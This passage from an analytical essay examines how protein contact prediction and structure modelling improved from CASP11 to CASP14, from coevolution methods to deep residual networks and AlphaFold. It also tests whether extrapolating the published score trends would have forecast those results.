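The contacts were only part of the reason for this success. Ovchinnikov, Kinch and colleagues (2015), in *Large-scale determination of previously unsolved protein structures using evolutionary information*, report that Rosetta failed to settle on a structure without them. But the group's automatic server, which had coevolution contacts and did not recombine its models in this way, was off by 11.6 ångströms. The second-best model came from Jones's group, whose server had predicted the top L/5 contacts more precisely than Baker's group had, at 84% against 77%. A forecast based only on L/5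 precision would therefore have picked the wrong winner on the most important target of the round. The comparison is imperfect, because L/5 covers only 51 of the several hundred contacts that Rosetta used.

Only one other target, the 108-residue T0824, gained in the same way. Baker's model of it scored 55.3 GDT_TS, against 41.2 for the next best. Smaller gains were more common. Baker's group reran its server without contacts on the 13 free-modelling domains where it had used them. The models made with contacts were better on 9 of the domains, and on 5 of those by more than 6 GDT_TS points. Jones's group scored above 40 on eight free-modelling targets, including one membrane protein with only 50 sufficiently different sequences. Coevolution was already useful beyond the two well-known cases, but it seldom produced an accurate structure.

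### Giving modellers the contacts

CASP11 also tested how much contacts helped modellers. After collecting the ordinary predictions, the organisers re-released some of the harder targets with extra information. In one version, modellers received contacts predicted by ten groups, usually the top L/5 from each. In another, they received only correct contacts, which the organisers had selected from the predictions by checking them against the experimental structure.

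Kinch, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of CASP11 Contact-Assisted Predictions*, compared each group's best assisted model with its own best unassisted one:

| Contacts supplied | Average change in GDT_TS | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | −0.19 | 4 of 23 significantly better, 7 significantly worse |
| Correct only | +22.9 | all but one of 24 significantly better |

The developers of another modelling program, BCL::Fold, also saw only minor improvements from the predicted contacts on twelve targets, as they report in *CASP11*.

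The first row is a poor guide to what the best contacts could do. The organisers had chosen the ten groups for their performance in 2012, before the new methods had made any difference at CASP, and Baker's contacts were not among those supplied. Baker's group improved its T0806 model only from 60.7 to 62.5 with the supplied contacts. The test shows that typical predicted contacts in 2014 contained too many errors to help, and that most groups could not identify the correct ones.

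The second row was more useful to a forecaster because it roughly indicates where better contact prediction might lead. The five strongest groups improved on their best unassisted models by an average of 43 GDT_TS points. Without help, two of those groups had averaged 29.5 and the rest of the field 22.5. Adding the average gain to these scores suggests that good modellers with correct contacts reached around 70, which is enough for the right fold but not for the fine detail.

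The estimate is imperfect because modellers received at most about one contact per residue, which is less information than a complete contact map would contain. They also knew that every contact was correct, a certainty no prediction program can provide. Still, the estimate suggests that better contacts could make predicted structures much more accurate, though probably not as accurate as experimental ones without some further improvement in modelling.

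### A fair forecast at the end of 2014

Most of these figures were published in 2015 and 2016, but the assessors presented their contact results at the CASP11 meeting. Marcin Skwark, who competed in CASP11, wrote in a talk announcement that the organisers considered contact prediction one of the round's "winners". A forecaster who attended the meeting, or knew someone who had, could have learned the main results by the end of 2014.

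That forecaster could have been confident that L/5 precision would keep rising, because most contact groups had not yet adopted the new methods and the leading group had made mistakes it could fix. More sequences were also becoming available. Kosciolek and Jones found that one large database had grown by 67% in the 14 months before CASP11. The forecaster could also reasonably have expected more models like the one for T0806 whenever a free-modelling target had a deep enough alignment.

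It was much less clear how often that would happen, and the two leading groups saw it differently in 2015. Baker's group, which stressed the opportunity, applied its method to 121 large families without known structures, mostly from bacteria, and obtained models it trusted for 58 of them. But it had selected these families for their deep alignments, while half of the CASP11 free-modelling targets had fewer sequences than residues. Kosciolek and Jones, who were more cautious, wrote that existing methods could not solve structure prediction through contacts alone. They doubted that more sequencing would solve the problem, because some proteins may have few relatives in nature.

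By CASP11, the evidence supported a forecast of correct folds for a growing minority of free-modelling targets. It gave little support to a forecast of 90 GDT_TS, since the round's standout prediction had scored 60.7 and good modellers seem to have reached only about 70 even with correct contacts.

The date of the jump was even harder to predict. Kosciolek and Jones thought progress could come from either many more sequences or methods that needed fewer. Database growth gave forecasters some basis for estimating when there would be enough sequences, but they had little evidence for timing better methods except MetaPSICOV, which its developers estimated had cut the number of sequences required from about 600 to 200.

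## What deep residual networks added in 2016 and 2017

By the summer of 2016, a few groups had contact predictors that needed fewer sequences, with the central idea taken from image recognition. A coevolution program scores residue pairs using the alignment of a single protein family. It does not use what contact maps usually look like, although a program could learn this from the thousands of structures that laboratories had solved.

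### The contact map as an image

A program can treat a contact map as a black-and-white image with one pixel for each pair of residues. The contacts form regular patterns because most proteins consist largely of helices, where the chain coils, and strands, where it runs nearly straight alongside other strands. If two neighbouring strands run in opposite directions and residue 20 touches residue 46, then residue 21 usually lies close to 45, residue 22 to 44, and so on, which makes a diagonal line on the map. Strands that run in the same direction make a line that slopes the other way. In a helix only every third or fourth residue faces a neighbouring helix, so contacts between two helices form a spaced grid.

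A pair's neighbours on the map are therefore evidence about the pair itself, and this evidence can be strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of all pairs touch and that a certain middling coupling score is five times as common among contacts as among other pairs. A pair with that score has a 9% chance of being a contact. Suppose the scores of the next pairs along the diagonal, on both sides, are independent evidence. If those scores are high, which happens 20 times as often around a contact as elsewhere, the chance rises to 67%. If they are low, which happens a quarter as often around a contact as elsewhere, the chance falls to about 2.5%.

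A program that weighs neighbours in this way can fill gaps in a line of contacts and discard isolated high scores. This should help most when the alignment is shallow and the coupling scores are noisy.

Convolutional neural networks, the usual tool for images, suit this task well. Each layer passes a small window over the grid and computes new values for every cell from the old values inside the window. It uses the same weights everywhere, so the network can apply a pattern learned from one protein to any position in another, whatever that protein's length. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a deep network can use evidence from a much wider area than a single window covers. Very deep networks were hard to train until computer vision researchers introduced the residual network in 2015.

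### Inside the residual network

Jinbo Xu's group at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago applied the new design to proteins within months. *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2017) describes their five-step method, which was already public in a September 2016 preprint.

1. **Inputs.** The program builds an alignment and derives 26 numbers for each residue. Twenty describe which amino acids occur at that position in the family, three give the predicted chances that the residue belongs to a helix, a strand or neither, and three describe how exposed it probably is to water.
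2. **One-dimensional network.** Six convolutional layers pass a window of 17 residues along the chain. Each layer extends the reach by eight residues on either side, so the final values for a residue can depend on the 48 residues before it and the 48 after it.
3. **Conversion to pairs.** For residues i and j, the program joins the values for i, for j and for the residue midway between them into one list. It adds the pair's coupling score from CCMpred, a fast pseudolikelihood program, the mutual information between the two columns, and an estimate of how strongly the two types of amino acid attract each other. A protein of 150 residues now has a grid of 150 by 150 cells, each with its own list of numbers.
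4. **Two-dimensional network.** About 60 convolutional layers pass windows of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 cells over this grid. Even with the smaller window, the result for a pair can depend on cells up to 60 places away in every direction.
5. **Output.** A final formula, a logistic regression, turns the values in each cell into a probability that the two residues touch.

Both networks consist of residual blocks with two convolutional layers each. If X is the input to a block and f(X) is what its layers compute, the output is

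X + f(X)

Each block in a residual network adds its output to its input, so it only has to learn a correction. This also lets information pass through dozens of layers without fading.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on up to 6,767 proteins with known structures, adjusting its parameters to make the true contacts as probable as possible. They gave contacts extra weight because so few pairs are in contact. The network predicts all the pairs in a protein together, and the group trained all its two-dimensional layers at once, so later layers can learn to correct the errors of earlier ones. MetaPSICOV, the best contact predictor at CASP11, also had a second stage that considered neighbouring pairs, but its developers had trained the two stages separately. The memory of a single graphics card kept the new network below 100 layers, and the group planned to spread it over several cards to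 test whether hundreds would work better.

### Tests against older methods

Wang and colleagues compared their network with CCMpred, which uses coevolution alone, and with MetaPSICOV. They removed every training protein that shared more than 25% of its sequence with a test protein or had even a weak database match to one. They also entered the method in CAMEO, an automated blind test that sends out new targets every week. These are the L/5 precisions:

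| Test set | CCMpred | MetaPSICOV | Residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 protein families, many of them large | 76% | 87% | 96% |
| 105 CASP11 targets | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| 76 hard CAMEO targets from 2015 and 2016 | 26% | 42% | 65% |
| 398 membrane proteins | 45% | 55% | 73% |
| 41 hard CAMEO targets, blind, autumn 2016 | 34% | 54% | 75% |

The differences between methods are more informative than the absolute scores. MetaPSICOV scored 27% on the free-modelling domains of CASP11 but 54% here, largely because this wider set includes proteins with known relatives. The residual network used only some of MetaPSICOV's inputs, yet led it by 18 to 23 percentage points on every set except the large families, where there was little room to improve. The lead was just as large on the blind CAMEO targets, and that result matters most because nobody could have tuned the network to them.

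The results on membrane proteins are good evidence that the network had not simply memorised contact maps from its training set. Only about 100 of the training proteins were membrane proteins, and leaving them out hardly changed the accuracy. Models built from the predicted contacts had a TM score above 0.5, which usually means the right fold, for 208 of the 398 membrane proteins. When the group instead used structures from the training set as templates, only 10 proteins got a model above that score.

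The group built these models with a simple program that uses only the predicted contacts, helices and strands, with no energy function. The network's contacts produced a model with a TM score above 0.6 for 203 of the 579 proteins outside the large families. MetaPSICOV's contacts did so for 79 and CCMpred's for 62.

One target in the blind test was a human protein of 217 residues with only about 65 sufficiently different sequences. A known fruit fly protein shares 35% of its sequence but folds differently, and the other servers mistakenly used it as a template. None of them scored above 0.48, while the contact-based model scored 0.71. Another target had 260 residues, almost the same length as T0806, the success of CASP11, but roughly a tenth as many sequences. The network got 96% of its top L/5 contacts right, against 27% for MetaPSICOV. These contacts were enough to give the model the right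 fold but not to place its atoms accurately, and its backbone error was 7.1 ångströms, about twice that of the T0806 model.

The group also tested which parts of the method mattered. Cutting the two-dimensional network from 60 layers to 30 lowered precision on the top L/10 contacts by about 3 points, and cutting it to 9 lowered precision by about 10. Removing the CCMpred scores reduced it by 15 points or more. The network still had mutual information in that test, so the full contribution of coevolution was probably larger. Deep networks therefore added to the coevolution methods of 2014 and could not have replaced them.

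### Two smaller networks

Other groups had the same idea at about the same time. *Protein contact prediction from amino acid co-evolution using convolutional networks* (Golkov, Skwark and colleagues, 2016) described plmConv, a network with only three layers. It received the full 21 by 21 table of couplings for each residue pair instead of a single score. The first layer compressed these 441 numbers to 128, which encourages the network to group amino acids with similar properties. The other two layers combined evidence from a 15 by 15 block of residue pairs.

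The group trained plmConv on just 231 proteins from CASP9 and CASP10 and tested it on 89 from CASP11, to imitate a real forecast. Its L/5 precision was 62%, against 52% for MetaPSICOV and 46% for the coevolution program that supplied its couplings. That program and plmConv used identical coevolution data, so the 16-point gain came from the network alone.

plmConv did much worse in the blind test. According to TTIC's *CASP12 RRRanking*, a table published by Xu's institute, it averaged 21.7% at CASP12 on the top L/5 medium- and long-range contacts, which was below GREMLIN, a method with no such network, at 25.5%. The cause is uncertain, but plmConv used no evidence apart from couplings, and in its developers' own tests MetaPSICOV had done slightly better on the shallowest alignments. These were common among the free-modelling targets of CASP12. A forecaster in 2016 therefore had good reason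 to discount a new method's results on old targets until it had passed a blind test.

*Enhancing Evolutionary Couplings with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Palmedo and colleagues, 2018), first published online in December 2017, describes DeepContact, a network of nine convolutional layers from the University of Illinois and MIT. The team put each superfamily, a group of distantly related proteins, entirely in either the training data or the test data. A version trained only on CCMpred's scores still predicted contacts much better than CCMpred did. The full version improved precision on the top L/2 contacts by 19 to 25 points across three test sets.

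The group then examined what the first layer had learned by averaging, for each filter, the parts of many maps that triggered its strongest responses. Some filters responded to the lines made by paired strands and distinguished strands running in the same direction from those running in opposite directions. Others responded to the grid made by helices, which has a spacing of three to four residues. This is direct evidence that the network used the regular patterns in contact maps, as the comparison with images would suggest.

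In one protein that the DeepContact group examined, most of the network's false contacts lay right beside true ones, and the other two were real contacts between two copies of the protein. The output looked like a map of distances, although the group had trained the network only on yes-or-no contacts. Both this group and Xu's suggested that networks could extract more distance information.

### The blind test at CASP12

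CASP12 collected predictions between May and August 2016, before Xu's group had fully implemented its method. The group's entry, RaptorX-Contact, had the best average L/5 precision on the 38 free-modelling domains, at 47%. Schaarschmidt and colleagues, who assessed the predictions, found that 26 groups beat the best score from CASP11 and that 12 of them passed 40%. For almost half of the targets, at least one group predicted the top L/5 medium- and long-range contacts with over 90% precision.

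The assessors placed RaptorX-Contact first in their main ranking but found no significant difference in precision among the leading groups. In TTIC's table, which includes medium-range contacts, it scored 55.8%, ahead of an updated MetaPSICOV at 51.3% and DeepContact, which had entered as iFold_1, at 50.9%. Liu and colleagues compared RaptorX-Contact and DeepContact, both convolutional networks, on the 37 domains for which both had submitted predictions. RaptorX-Contact was slightly ahead when medium-range contacts were included, and DeepContact was slightly ahead on long-range contacts alone. MetaPSICOV's main network had only two hidden layers, so much greater depth had brought only a small advantage in the official results.

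The complete version of RaptorX-Contact did considerably better, with Xu's group reporting an average precision of 59% on the same 38 domains. The group ran this test after the round, so it was not blind. But a competing group found nearly the same precision, 58.6%, when it tested RaptorX-Contact on 22 of the CASP12 free-modelling targets for *DeepConPred2* (2018). RaptorX-Contact's lead over MetaPSICOV in the blind CAMEO test also makes the figure believable.

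### From contacts to structures

Predicted structures also improved, and models for half of the free-modelling targets longer than 100 residues scored above 50 GDT_TS. Accurate models were much more common for targets with deep alignments, and Moult and colleagues concluded that better contacts were the main reason for the improvement. For the target with the deepest alignment, 5,095 sequences, L/5 precision was 100% and one group's model reached 80 GDT_TS, while twenty server models of the same protein averaged 39.

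That group had also used its contacts to find templates that a sequence search had missed. Other groups attributed part of their success to finding the boundaries between domains more reliably, or to estimating which parts of a model were wrong and rebuilding them. So good contacts did not guarantee a good model. When Liu and colleagues gave DeepContact's predictions for 36 free-modelling targets to a standard folding program, without further refinement, only four models had a TM score above 0.5. With CCMpred's contacts, no model scored above 0.3.

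Schaarschmidt and colleagues tested the link between contacts and structures on a larger scale. For 14 single-domain targets, they gave the fragment-assembly program Rosetta each group's predicted contacts in lists of various lengths, producing about 2.6 million models. Among the five models Rosetta ranked highest in each run, the best score on any target was 45 GDT_TS without contacts and 70 with them. More precise contacts usually produced better models, but there were large exceptions. On one target, some predictions with nearly 100% precision brought little or no improvement.

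The best contact predictors did not always help most, either. For most of the seven targets that Rosetta could model reasonably well, contacts from DeepContact and its sister entry made the best model worse. The two groups whose contacts helped most ranked outside the top five for contact prediction. Liu and colleagues objected that DeepContact had performed unusually badly on this small subset, and in their own test its contacts produced a better model than CCMpred's for every target. Their objection is reasonable, and the assessors noted that their own procedure penalized false contacts severely and generated only 1,000 models per run. Still, the assessors' test suggests that L/5 precision was a better guide to progress across the field than to the quality of any particular model.

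### Why precision rose

Researchers have suggested three main causes for the rise from 27% to 47%: better networks, the spread of coevolution methods to more groups, and growth in the sequence databases. A later review, *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, credits residual networks with the whole rise from 27% at CASP11 to 74% at CASP13. This probably gives them too much credit for the rise up to CASP12.

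The best evidence comes from Buchan and Jones (2017), in *Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12*. They ran their CASP11 program again on CASP12 targets and compared it with their new one, which had a wider network and an extra hidden layer. The new program scored 45.5%, only about two points above the old one's 43.6%. The old program, with its method unchanged, scored some 16 points higher than it had at CASP11. The comparison with CASP11 is less exact, because the rerun left out some domains and may have included a few easier borderline targets.

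Much of the difference comes from six domains at CASP12 that each had more than 500 sufficiently different sequences, compared with one such domain at CASP11. Without those six, the new program's average falls from 43% to 35%. The median free-modelling domain had 42 such sequences at CASP12 and 44 at CASP11, so typical targets had not become easier. Buchan and Jones estimated that their own improvements, including a better way of aligning separate domains, added no more than 5 percentage points, and that the targets and available sequences added about 13.

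The assessors had described the CASP11 and CASP12 targets as very similar, and the organisers' usual difficulty scale had not shown a large change. Both findings are compatible with Buchan and Jones's result because, as Moult and colleagues acknowledge, the scale measures how useful the closest template is and ignores how many related sequences exist. One target can therefore be as hard as another on this scale but much easier for a contact predictor.

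It remains unclear how much of the 13 points came from database growth and how much from luck in the choice of targets. Schaarschmidt and colleagues found that alignment depth accounted for about 56% of the variation in precision between targets, which confirms that depth matters but does not explain why more targets had deep alignments in 2016. Separating the two would require predicting the CASP12 targets again using only the sequences available in 2014. The difference matters to forecasters because database growth would probably continue, while a lucky set of targets might not recur.

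The spread of coevolution methods can explain why many weaker groups caught up, but not why the best score rose, because the 2014 winner had already combined three coevolution programs. The weaker groups also caught up less than their scores suggested. Twenty-six groups beat the 2014 program's old score of 27%, but that program would have scored about 43% on the new targets, and at least 14 of the 26 did not get past 40%.

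The effect of the networks is clearest when different methods predict the same proteins, because differences in targets and databases then matter much less. The CCMpred-only version of DeepContact and the first tests of plmConv both show a network extracting extra information from coevolution data. *Analysis of several key factors influencing deep learning-based inter-residue contact prediction* later reported 69% precision for a deep network on the top L/5 medium-range contacts in 108 CASP13 domains, compared with 38% for CCMpred.

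The most useful comparison for estimating what residual networks in particular had added by the end of 2017 is between the complete RaptorX-Contact, at 59%, and the updated MetaPSICOV, at 43% on nearly the same domains. This 16-point gap is close to the 18 to 23 points that Xu's group had found against the older MetaPSICOV. Very little of it was visible in the official CASP12 scores. An observer relying on those scores would have overestimated how much methods had improved between the two rounds and underestimated the best method then available.

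## Whether extending the trends would have predicted the results

A forecaster who knew nothing about residual networks could still have extrapolated from the published scores using only arithmetic. Anyone can repeat the calculation for each forecast date and compare the projected scores with the actual ones.

### Contact precision

Schaarschmidt and colleagues report that the best group's average L/5 precision on free-modelling targets was 21% at CASP10, 27% at CASP11 and 47% at CASP12. After CASP12, a forecaster who expected the latest gain of 20 points to repeat could have predicted 67% at CASP13 and 87% at CASP14. One who used the average gain over the two rounds, 13 points, could have predicted 60% and 73%.

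A straight line fails here because one more gain of 20 points would take precision to 107%. Multiplying the odds by a constant factor each round, which is a straight line on the log-odds scale, keeps precision below 100%. The odds are the share of predictions that are right divided by the share that are wrong, so a precision of 27% gives odds of 27/73, or 0.37, and 47% gives 47/53, or 0.89. Between CASP11 and CASP12 the odds grew by a factor of 2.4. Multiplying 0.89 by 2.4 gives odds of 2.13, or a precision of 68%, and multiplying by 2.4 again gives 5.1, or 84%. The average factor over the two rounds was 1.83, which gives 62% and then 75%.

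The table applies both rules at all three forecast dates.

| Forecast made after | Assumption | CASP12 | CASP13 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP11 | Latest gain repeats | 33% | 39% | 45% |
| CASP11 | Latest gain repeats, log-odds | 34% | 42% | 50% |
| CASP12 | Latest gain repeats | | 67% | 87% |
| CASP12 | Latest gain repeats, log-odds | | 68% | 84% |
| CASP12 | Average gain repeats | | 60% | 73% |
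| CASP12 | Average gain repeats, log-odds | | 62% | 75% |
| CASP13 | Latest gain repeats | | | 93% |
| CASP13 | Latest gain repeats, log-odds | | | 86% |
| **Best result** | | **47%** | **70%** | **about 66%** |

The forecasts made after CASP12 were fairly accurate for 2018. The winning group, again RaptorX-Contact, averaged 70%, two or three points above the forecasts that repeat the latest gain. *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13* (Shrestha, Fajardo and colleagues, 2019) still called the improvement "unexpectedly strong". A second large gain in a row was surprising after the long plateau. The whole field also improved, since the 2016 winner's 47% would not have ranked in the top 37% of groups in 2018.

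Forecasts from the other two dates were poor. Someone extending the scores after CASP11 would have expected about 33% in 2016 and 40% in 2018, which were too low by 14 and 30 points. Someone doing the same after CASP13 had an extra data point and a run of two large gains, and their forecast for 2020 would have been too high by 20 points or more. The rule worked once in three attempts, and the forecaster could not have known beforehand which attempt would succeed.

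### Two figures for 2018

Some publications, including the review *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, give the best precision at CASP13 as 74.4% instead of 70%. Both figures are correct for RaptorX-Contact, but they cover different sets of domains. The 70% figure, from Shrestha and colleagues, covers the 31 free-modelling domains that have long-range contacts. The 74.4% figure covers 43 domains because it also includes 12 borderline ones, for which a distant template exists. If those 12 account for the whole difference, RaptorX-Contact must have averaged about 86% on them.

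*A-Prot*, a paper on a later prediction program, lists scores for three CASP13 groups on the 43 domains. RaptorX-Contact scored 74.4%, the first AlphaFold 74.2% and TripletRes, from Yang Zhang's group, 70.0%. The table is adapted from *DeepDist*, which copied these results from each group's own paper. A figure of 70% for CASP13 can therefore mean the winner's score on the harder set or TripletRes's score on the easier one.

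The forecasts above start from free-modelling scores, so 70% is the right figure to compare them with. Compared with the figure for the larger set, even the highest forecast for 2018 would look six points too low.

### Contact precision at CASP14

The choice of targets matters more in 2020. A forecaster who repeated the average gain after CASP12 would have predicted precision of about 60% in 2018 and about 75% in 2020. The best group at CASP14 reached 75.1% on free-modelling and borderline domains together, according to the same review, but the match is a coincidence, because precision on this set of targets was already 74.4% in 2018.

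There was no rise on free-modelling targets alone. *Assessing the accuracy of contact and distance predictions in CASP14* (Ruiz-Serra, Pontes and colleagues, 2021) reports that the top five groups averaged 64%, compared with 65% for the top five in 2018, and that the leading groups reached an upper limit of about 66%.

They suspect that harder targets hid some progress. About 30% of the free-modelling targets in 2020 had fewer than 0.2 sufficiently different sequences per residue, compared with about 10% in 2018. The 2020 targets also contained fewer strands, and contacts between strands are the easiest to predict. *Evaluation of contact and distance prediction in CASP14* (Lepore, 2020) had given the same explanation at the meeting.

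Comparing targets with similar alignments supports this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues took the best prediction that any group made for each target. For targets whose alignments had fewer than 0.2 sequences per residue, the average precision of these predictions rose from 29% in 2018 to 38% in 2020. For targets with deeper alignments, it rose from 52% to 61%, a gain of nine points in both cases. These figures are lower than the ones above, probably because they count a longer list of contacts. Contact prediction was therefore still improving, though less than half as fast as a forecaster extending the previous two rounds would have expected.

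The 2020 figures also leave out the best predictor. AlphaFold 2 did not take part in the distance category, which CASP introduced that year alongside contacts, and it is not among the leading contact groups. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measured the distances in its submitted models to calculate what it would have scored in the distance category. The score is the precision averaged over ten ranges of distance between residues. For long-range pairs in free-modelling targets, AlphaFold 2's models scored 62%, while the top five groups in the category averaged 32%.

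They also used submitted models to relate this measure to GDT_TS. A distance precision of 32% corresponds to a GDT_TS of about 50, and 55% corresponds to 80 or 85. Contacts taken from AlphaFold 2's models would presumably have scored far above 66%, and might well have reached the 84% to 93% that the steeper forecasts implied. So the levelling-off in 2020 describes the groups that still entered the contact category, and we can't tell from it whether anyone was right about the best contact map then obtainable.

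### Better methods or more data

Extending a trend makes sense if whatever produced the last gain is likely to continue. The gains from CASP11 to CASP12 and from CASP12 to CASP13 were similar, at 20 and 23 points, but they seem to have had different causes.

The clearest evidence about the gain in 2018 is a test that Jinbo Xu ran just before CASP13. He ran the program his group was about to enter on 37 hard targets from CASP12, using the alignments from 2016 so that newly discovered sequences could not help. Xu's slides, *Distance-based Protein Folding Powered by Deep Learning*, list the resulting precisions as 43.1%, 56.9%, 66.9% and 73.8%, and a later table labels them L, L/2, L/5 and L/10. The L/5 precision, 66.9%, is the one to compare with the 47% from CASP12, because the 43.1% is for a list five times as long as the usual one.

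On nearly the same proteins, the group's unfinished 2016 entry scored 47%, the complete version 59% and the 2018 version 67%. Better methods therefore account for about 20 points, almost the whole rise to the 70% reached at CASP13. The predicted structures improved too. With the old alignments, the 2018 program produced the right fold for 21 of the 37 targets, while Baker's and Zhang's groups had each managed 11 in 2016. When Xu removed the direct-coupling scores and left the network only mutual information, L/5 precision fell to 61.9%, still well above the winning score from 2016.

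The test was not blind, because the CASP12 structures were public by 2018, and Xu's group could have made design choices that happened to suit those structures. But the program did about as well on the blind targets of CASP13, which makes serious overfitting unlikely. Extra training data can't explain the increase from 59% to 67%, because the group trained both versions on the same set of about 10,000 proteins.

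Other evidence also suggests that new sequences made little difference in 2018. Shrestha and colleagues searched large databases of DNA collected from soil, water and other environments for relatives of the CASP13 targets. They mostly found more sequences for proteins that already had many, and hardly any for those with few. In their overview of the round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues mention two free-modelling targets whose alignments these databases improved from barely adequate to good, but describe the general effect as modest.

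The gain in 2016 had been different. Buchan and Jones attributed about 13 points of their program's rise to the targets and the available sequences. A later run of the original MetaPSICOV suggests that much of this was luck. Its score had risen from 27% on the 2014 targets to about 44% on the 2016 targets, but it scored 25% when the organisers ran it as a control in 2018. If growing databases had caused most of the rise, its score should have stayed high in 2018, unless the organisers gave it old databases to search. The few unusually deep alignments at CASP12 are a more likely cause.

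Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the targets had changed. The best templates covered 61.5% of the average target in 2016 and 62% in 2018, with sequence identities of 12.2% and 10.6%, and they found no statistically significant difference in alignment depth. But with fewer than 40 targets in each round, such a test can easily miss a few very deep alignments, which are enough to raise an average by several points.

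The even rise from 27% to 47% to 70% was therefore partly a coincidence. Dividing the best score by the old program's score on the same targets gives a ratio of 1.0 in 2014, about 1.1 in 2016 and 2.8 in 2018. By this measure, the official results barely improved in 2016 and then jumped in 2018.

A careful forecaster who read Buchan and Jones in 2017 and subtracted the 13 points would have been left with a gain of 7 points and predicted only 54% for CASP13. The cruder forecast of 67% was much closer, but for the wrong reason. The same forecaster could also have read that the complete RaptorX-Contact reached 59% on the old targets. Other groups were likely to copy its network, and Xu's group had two years to improve it. Those facts supported a forecast of at least 60% without any trend line and pointed to the actual cause of the gain.

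### GDT_TS in 2018

For whole structures, the best starting point is the plot in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* of the mean GDT_TS that the best and second-best groups achieved on free-modelling targets. AlQuraishi averaged the gains from CASP10 to CASP12 and extended the line to CASP13. By his estimate, the first AlphaFold made 1.8 times the expected gain, while the runner-up's gain was almost exactly as expected.

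The 1.8 figure depends on averaging two very unequal gains. AlQuraishi also writes that the advance from CASP11 to CASP12 was about as large as AlphaFold's. If so, the round ending in 2016 gained about 1.8 times the two-round average, which leaves only about 0.2 times the average for the round ending in 2014. At the end of CASP12, a forecaster who repeated the average gain would have predicted the runner-up's score in 2018, and one who repeated the latest gain would have predicted AlphaFold's.

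The first AlphaFold's result was therefore at the upper end of what simple extrapolation would have predicted. CASP12 had departed from the trend much more sharply, with a gain roughly nine times the previous one. AlQuraishi notes that the CASP12 gain made few headlines, and thinks an academic group with AlphaFold's 2018 result would not have received as much publicity as DeepMind did.

AlphaFold's gain could be a somewhat larger multiple of the expected gain than the plot implies. AlQuraishi picked the top groups by the assessors' ranking, and at CASP10 the top-ranked group did not have the highest mean. Starting from a higher mean would make the expected gain smaller.

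### GDT_TS in 2020

AlQuraishi also wrote that if the trend including AlphaFold continued, the mean would reach about 85 two rounds later. In the journal version of the essay, *AlphaFold at CASP13* (2019), he estimated that this would take about five years. He doubted that the trend would continue without new ideas.

If the score rose in a straight line, after one round it would be halfway between the 2018 score and 85. AlQuraishi shows the 2018 score only on the plot, but other results narrow it down. Xu's slides give an average of 45.3 for Zhang's server, which AlQuraishi names as the runner-up. The organisers' trend line for the best model from any group stayed just above 60, and a single group's average would normally be lower. AlphaFold's 2018 mean was therefore probably between 50 and 60, which would put the halfway point between 68 and 73.

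If the slope of that line is AlphaFold's own gain, AlQuraishi's expected gain for the field was between 7 and 10 points per round. Adding one such gain to AlphaFold's 2018 score gives a forecast between 60 and 67 for CASP14.

These forecasts are best compared with AlphaFold 2's scores on free-modelling targets, where its median was 87.0. Its best-known score, 92.4, is a median over all targets, including those with good templates. AlQuraishi's plot shows means, and a few very poor scores lower a mean more than a median. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives AlphaFold 2's mean over all 96 targets as 88, about four points below the median. If the difference were the same on free-modelling targets, the mean there would be about 83. It could be lower, because two of the round's worst results were on free-modelling targets whose structures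 were determined by nuclear magnetic resonance. For one of those targets, AlphaFold 2's model fitted the raw data better than the official structure did.

| Forecast for CASP14 | Mean GDT_TS, free-modelling targets |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold gains the average amount | 60 to 67 |
| AlphaFold repeats its own gain of 2018 | 68 to 73 |
| **AlphaFold 2, estimated result** | **about 83** |

Even the more generous forecast was therefore 10 to 15 points too low. Comparing it with 92.4 would have made the error seem to be 20 points or more. On these estimates, AlphaFold 2 gained about 1.8 times as much as the first AlphaFold had, and more than three times the average gain of the earlier rounds, or nearly seven years of progress at that average rate in two years. A forecaster who chose the steeper of two reasonable trend lines could have approximately predicted the first AlphaFold's result, but no reasonable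 line from the same plot would have predicted AlphaFold 2's.

Extending the trend to 2020 would have predicted AlphaFold 2's results poorly but the other groups' results fairly well. Kryshtafovych and colleagues' overview of CASP14 found that other groups had advanced well beyond the first AlphaFold's level, and that automatic servers alone roughly matched the best results of 2018.

The forecast also depended on the choice of score. AlQuraishi drew a second plot using GDT_HA, a stricter measure that rewards fine detail. The best groups improved on this measure too, but were much further from a perfect score. Anyone who extended this line in 2018 would have expected near-experimental accuracy even later.

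### How much three points can support

Random variation alone makes these forecasts very uncertain. Suppose a method's precision has a standard deviation of 30 points across domains, which is plausible when some domains score close to zero and others 100%. Its average over about 40 domains then has a standard error of about 5 points.

Extending a line multiplies this error. Repeating the latest gain means calculating 2 × 47 − 27, which doubles any error in the 47 and gives a standard error of √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points. For CASP14 the calculation is 3 × 47 − 2 × 27, or 87%, with a standard error of about 18 points. That forecast should have been given as a range from about 50% to the maximum of 100%. Repeating the average gain gives smaller standard errors, about 8 and 11 points, because it depends less on any single round.

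By this calculation, the four forecasts for CASP13, from 60% to 68%, hardly differ, and the actual result of 70% is consistent with all of them. The forecasts for CASP14 are also consistent with almost any result. The calculation accounts only for chance in which proteins the laboratories supplied, not for the larger question of whether the causes of past progress would continue.

### Ceilings

Every score used here has a maximum, and progress has to slow near it. This was already affecting L/5 precision in 2018, when the best predictions for 10 of the 31 free-modelling targets were 100% correct, usually from many groups. If the winner reached 100% on all 10, it averaged about 56% on the other 21, and it would have had to raise that to about 81% to lift its overall figure from 70% to 87%. Many of those 21 targets had few related sequences, so they were also the hardest to improve. Using the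 log-odds scale keeps a forecast below 100% but doesn't account for this split between targets already at 100% and difficult ones.

CASP's organisers put the practical limit of GDT_TS at about 90, where their trend lines had long met the axis for the easiest targets. A forecaster could have known this in 2018, but allowing for the limit would have bent the line downwards, lowering the CASP14 forecast a little and moving it further from AlphaFold 2's actual result.

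The results after AlphaFold 2, however, could have been predicted from the limit. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) compares the best models for single proteins in the last three CASP rounds. In 2020 the median score was above 90 and the mean was just below it. Both rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all at CASP16 in 2024, even though entrants could by then use AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's next system.

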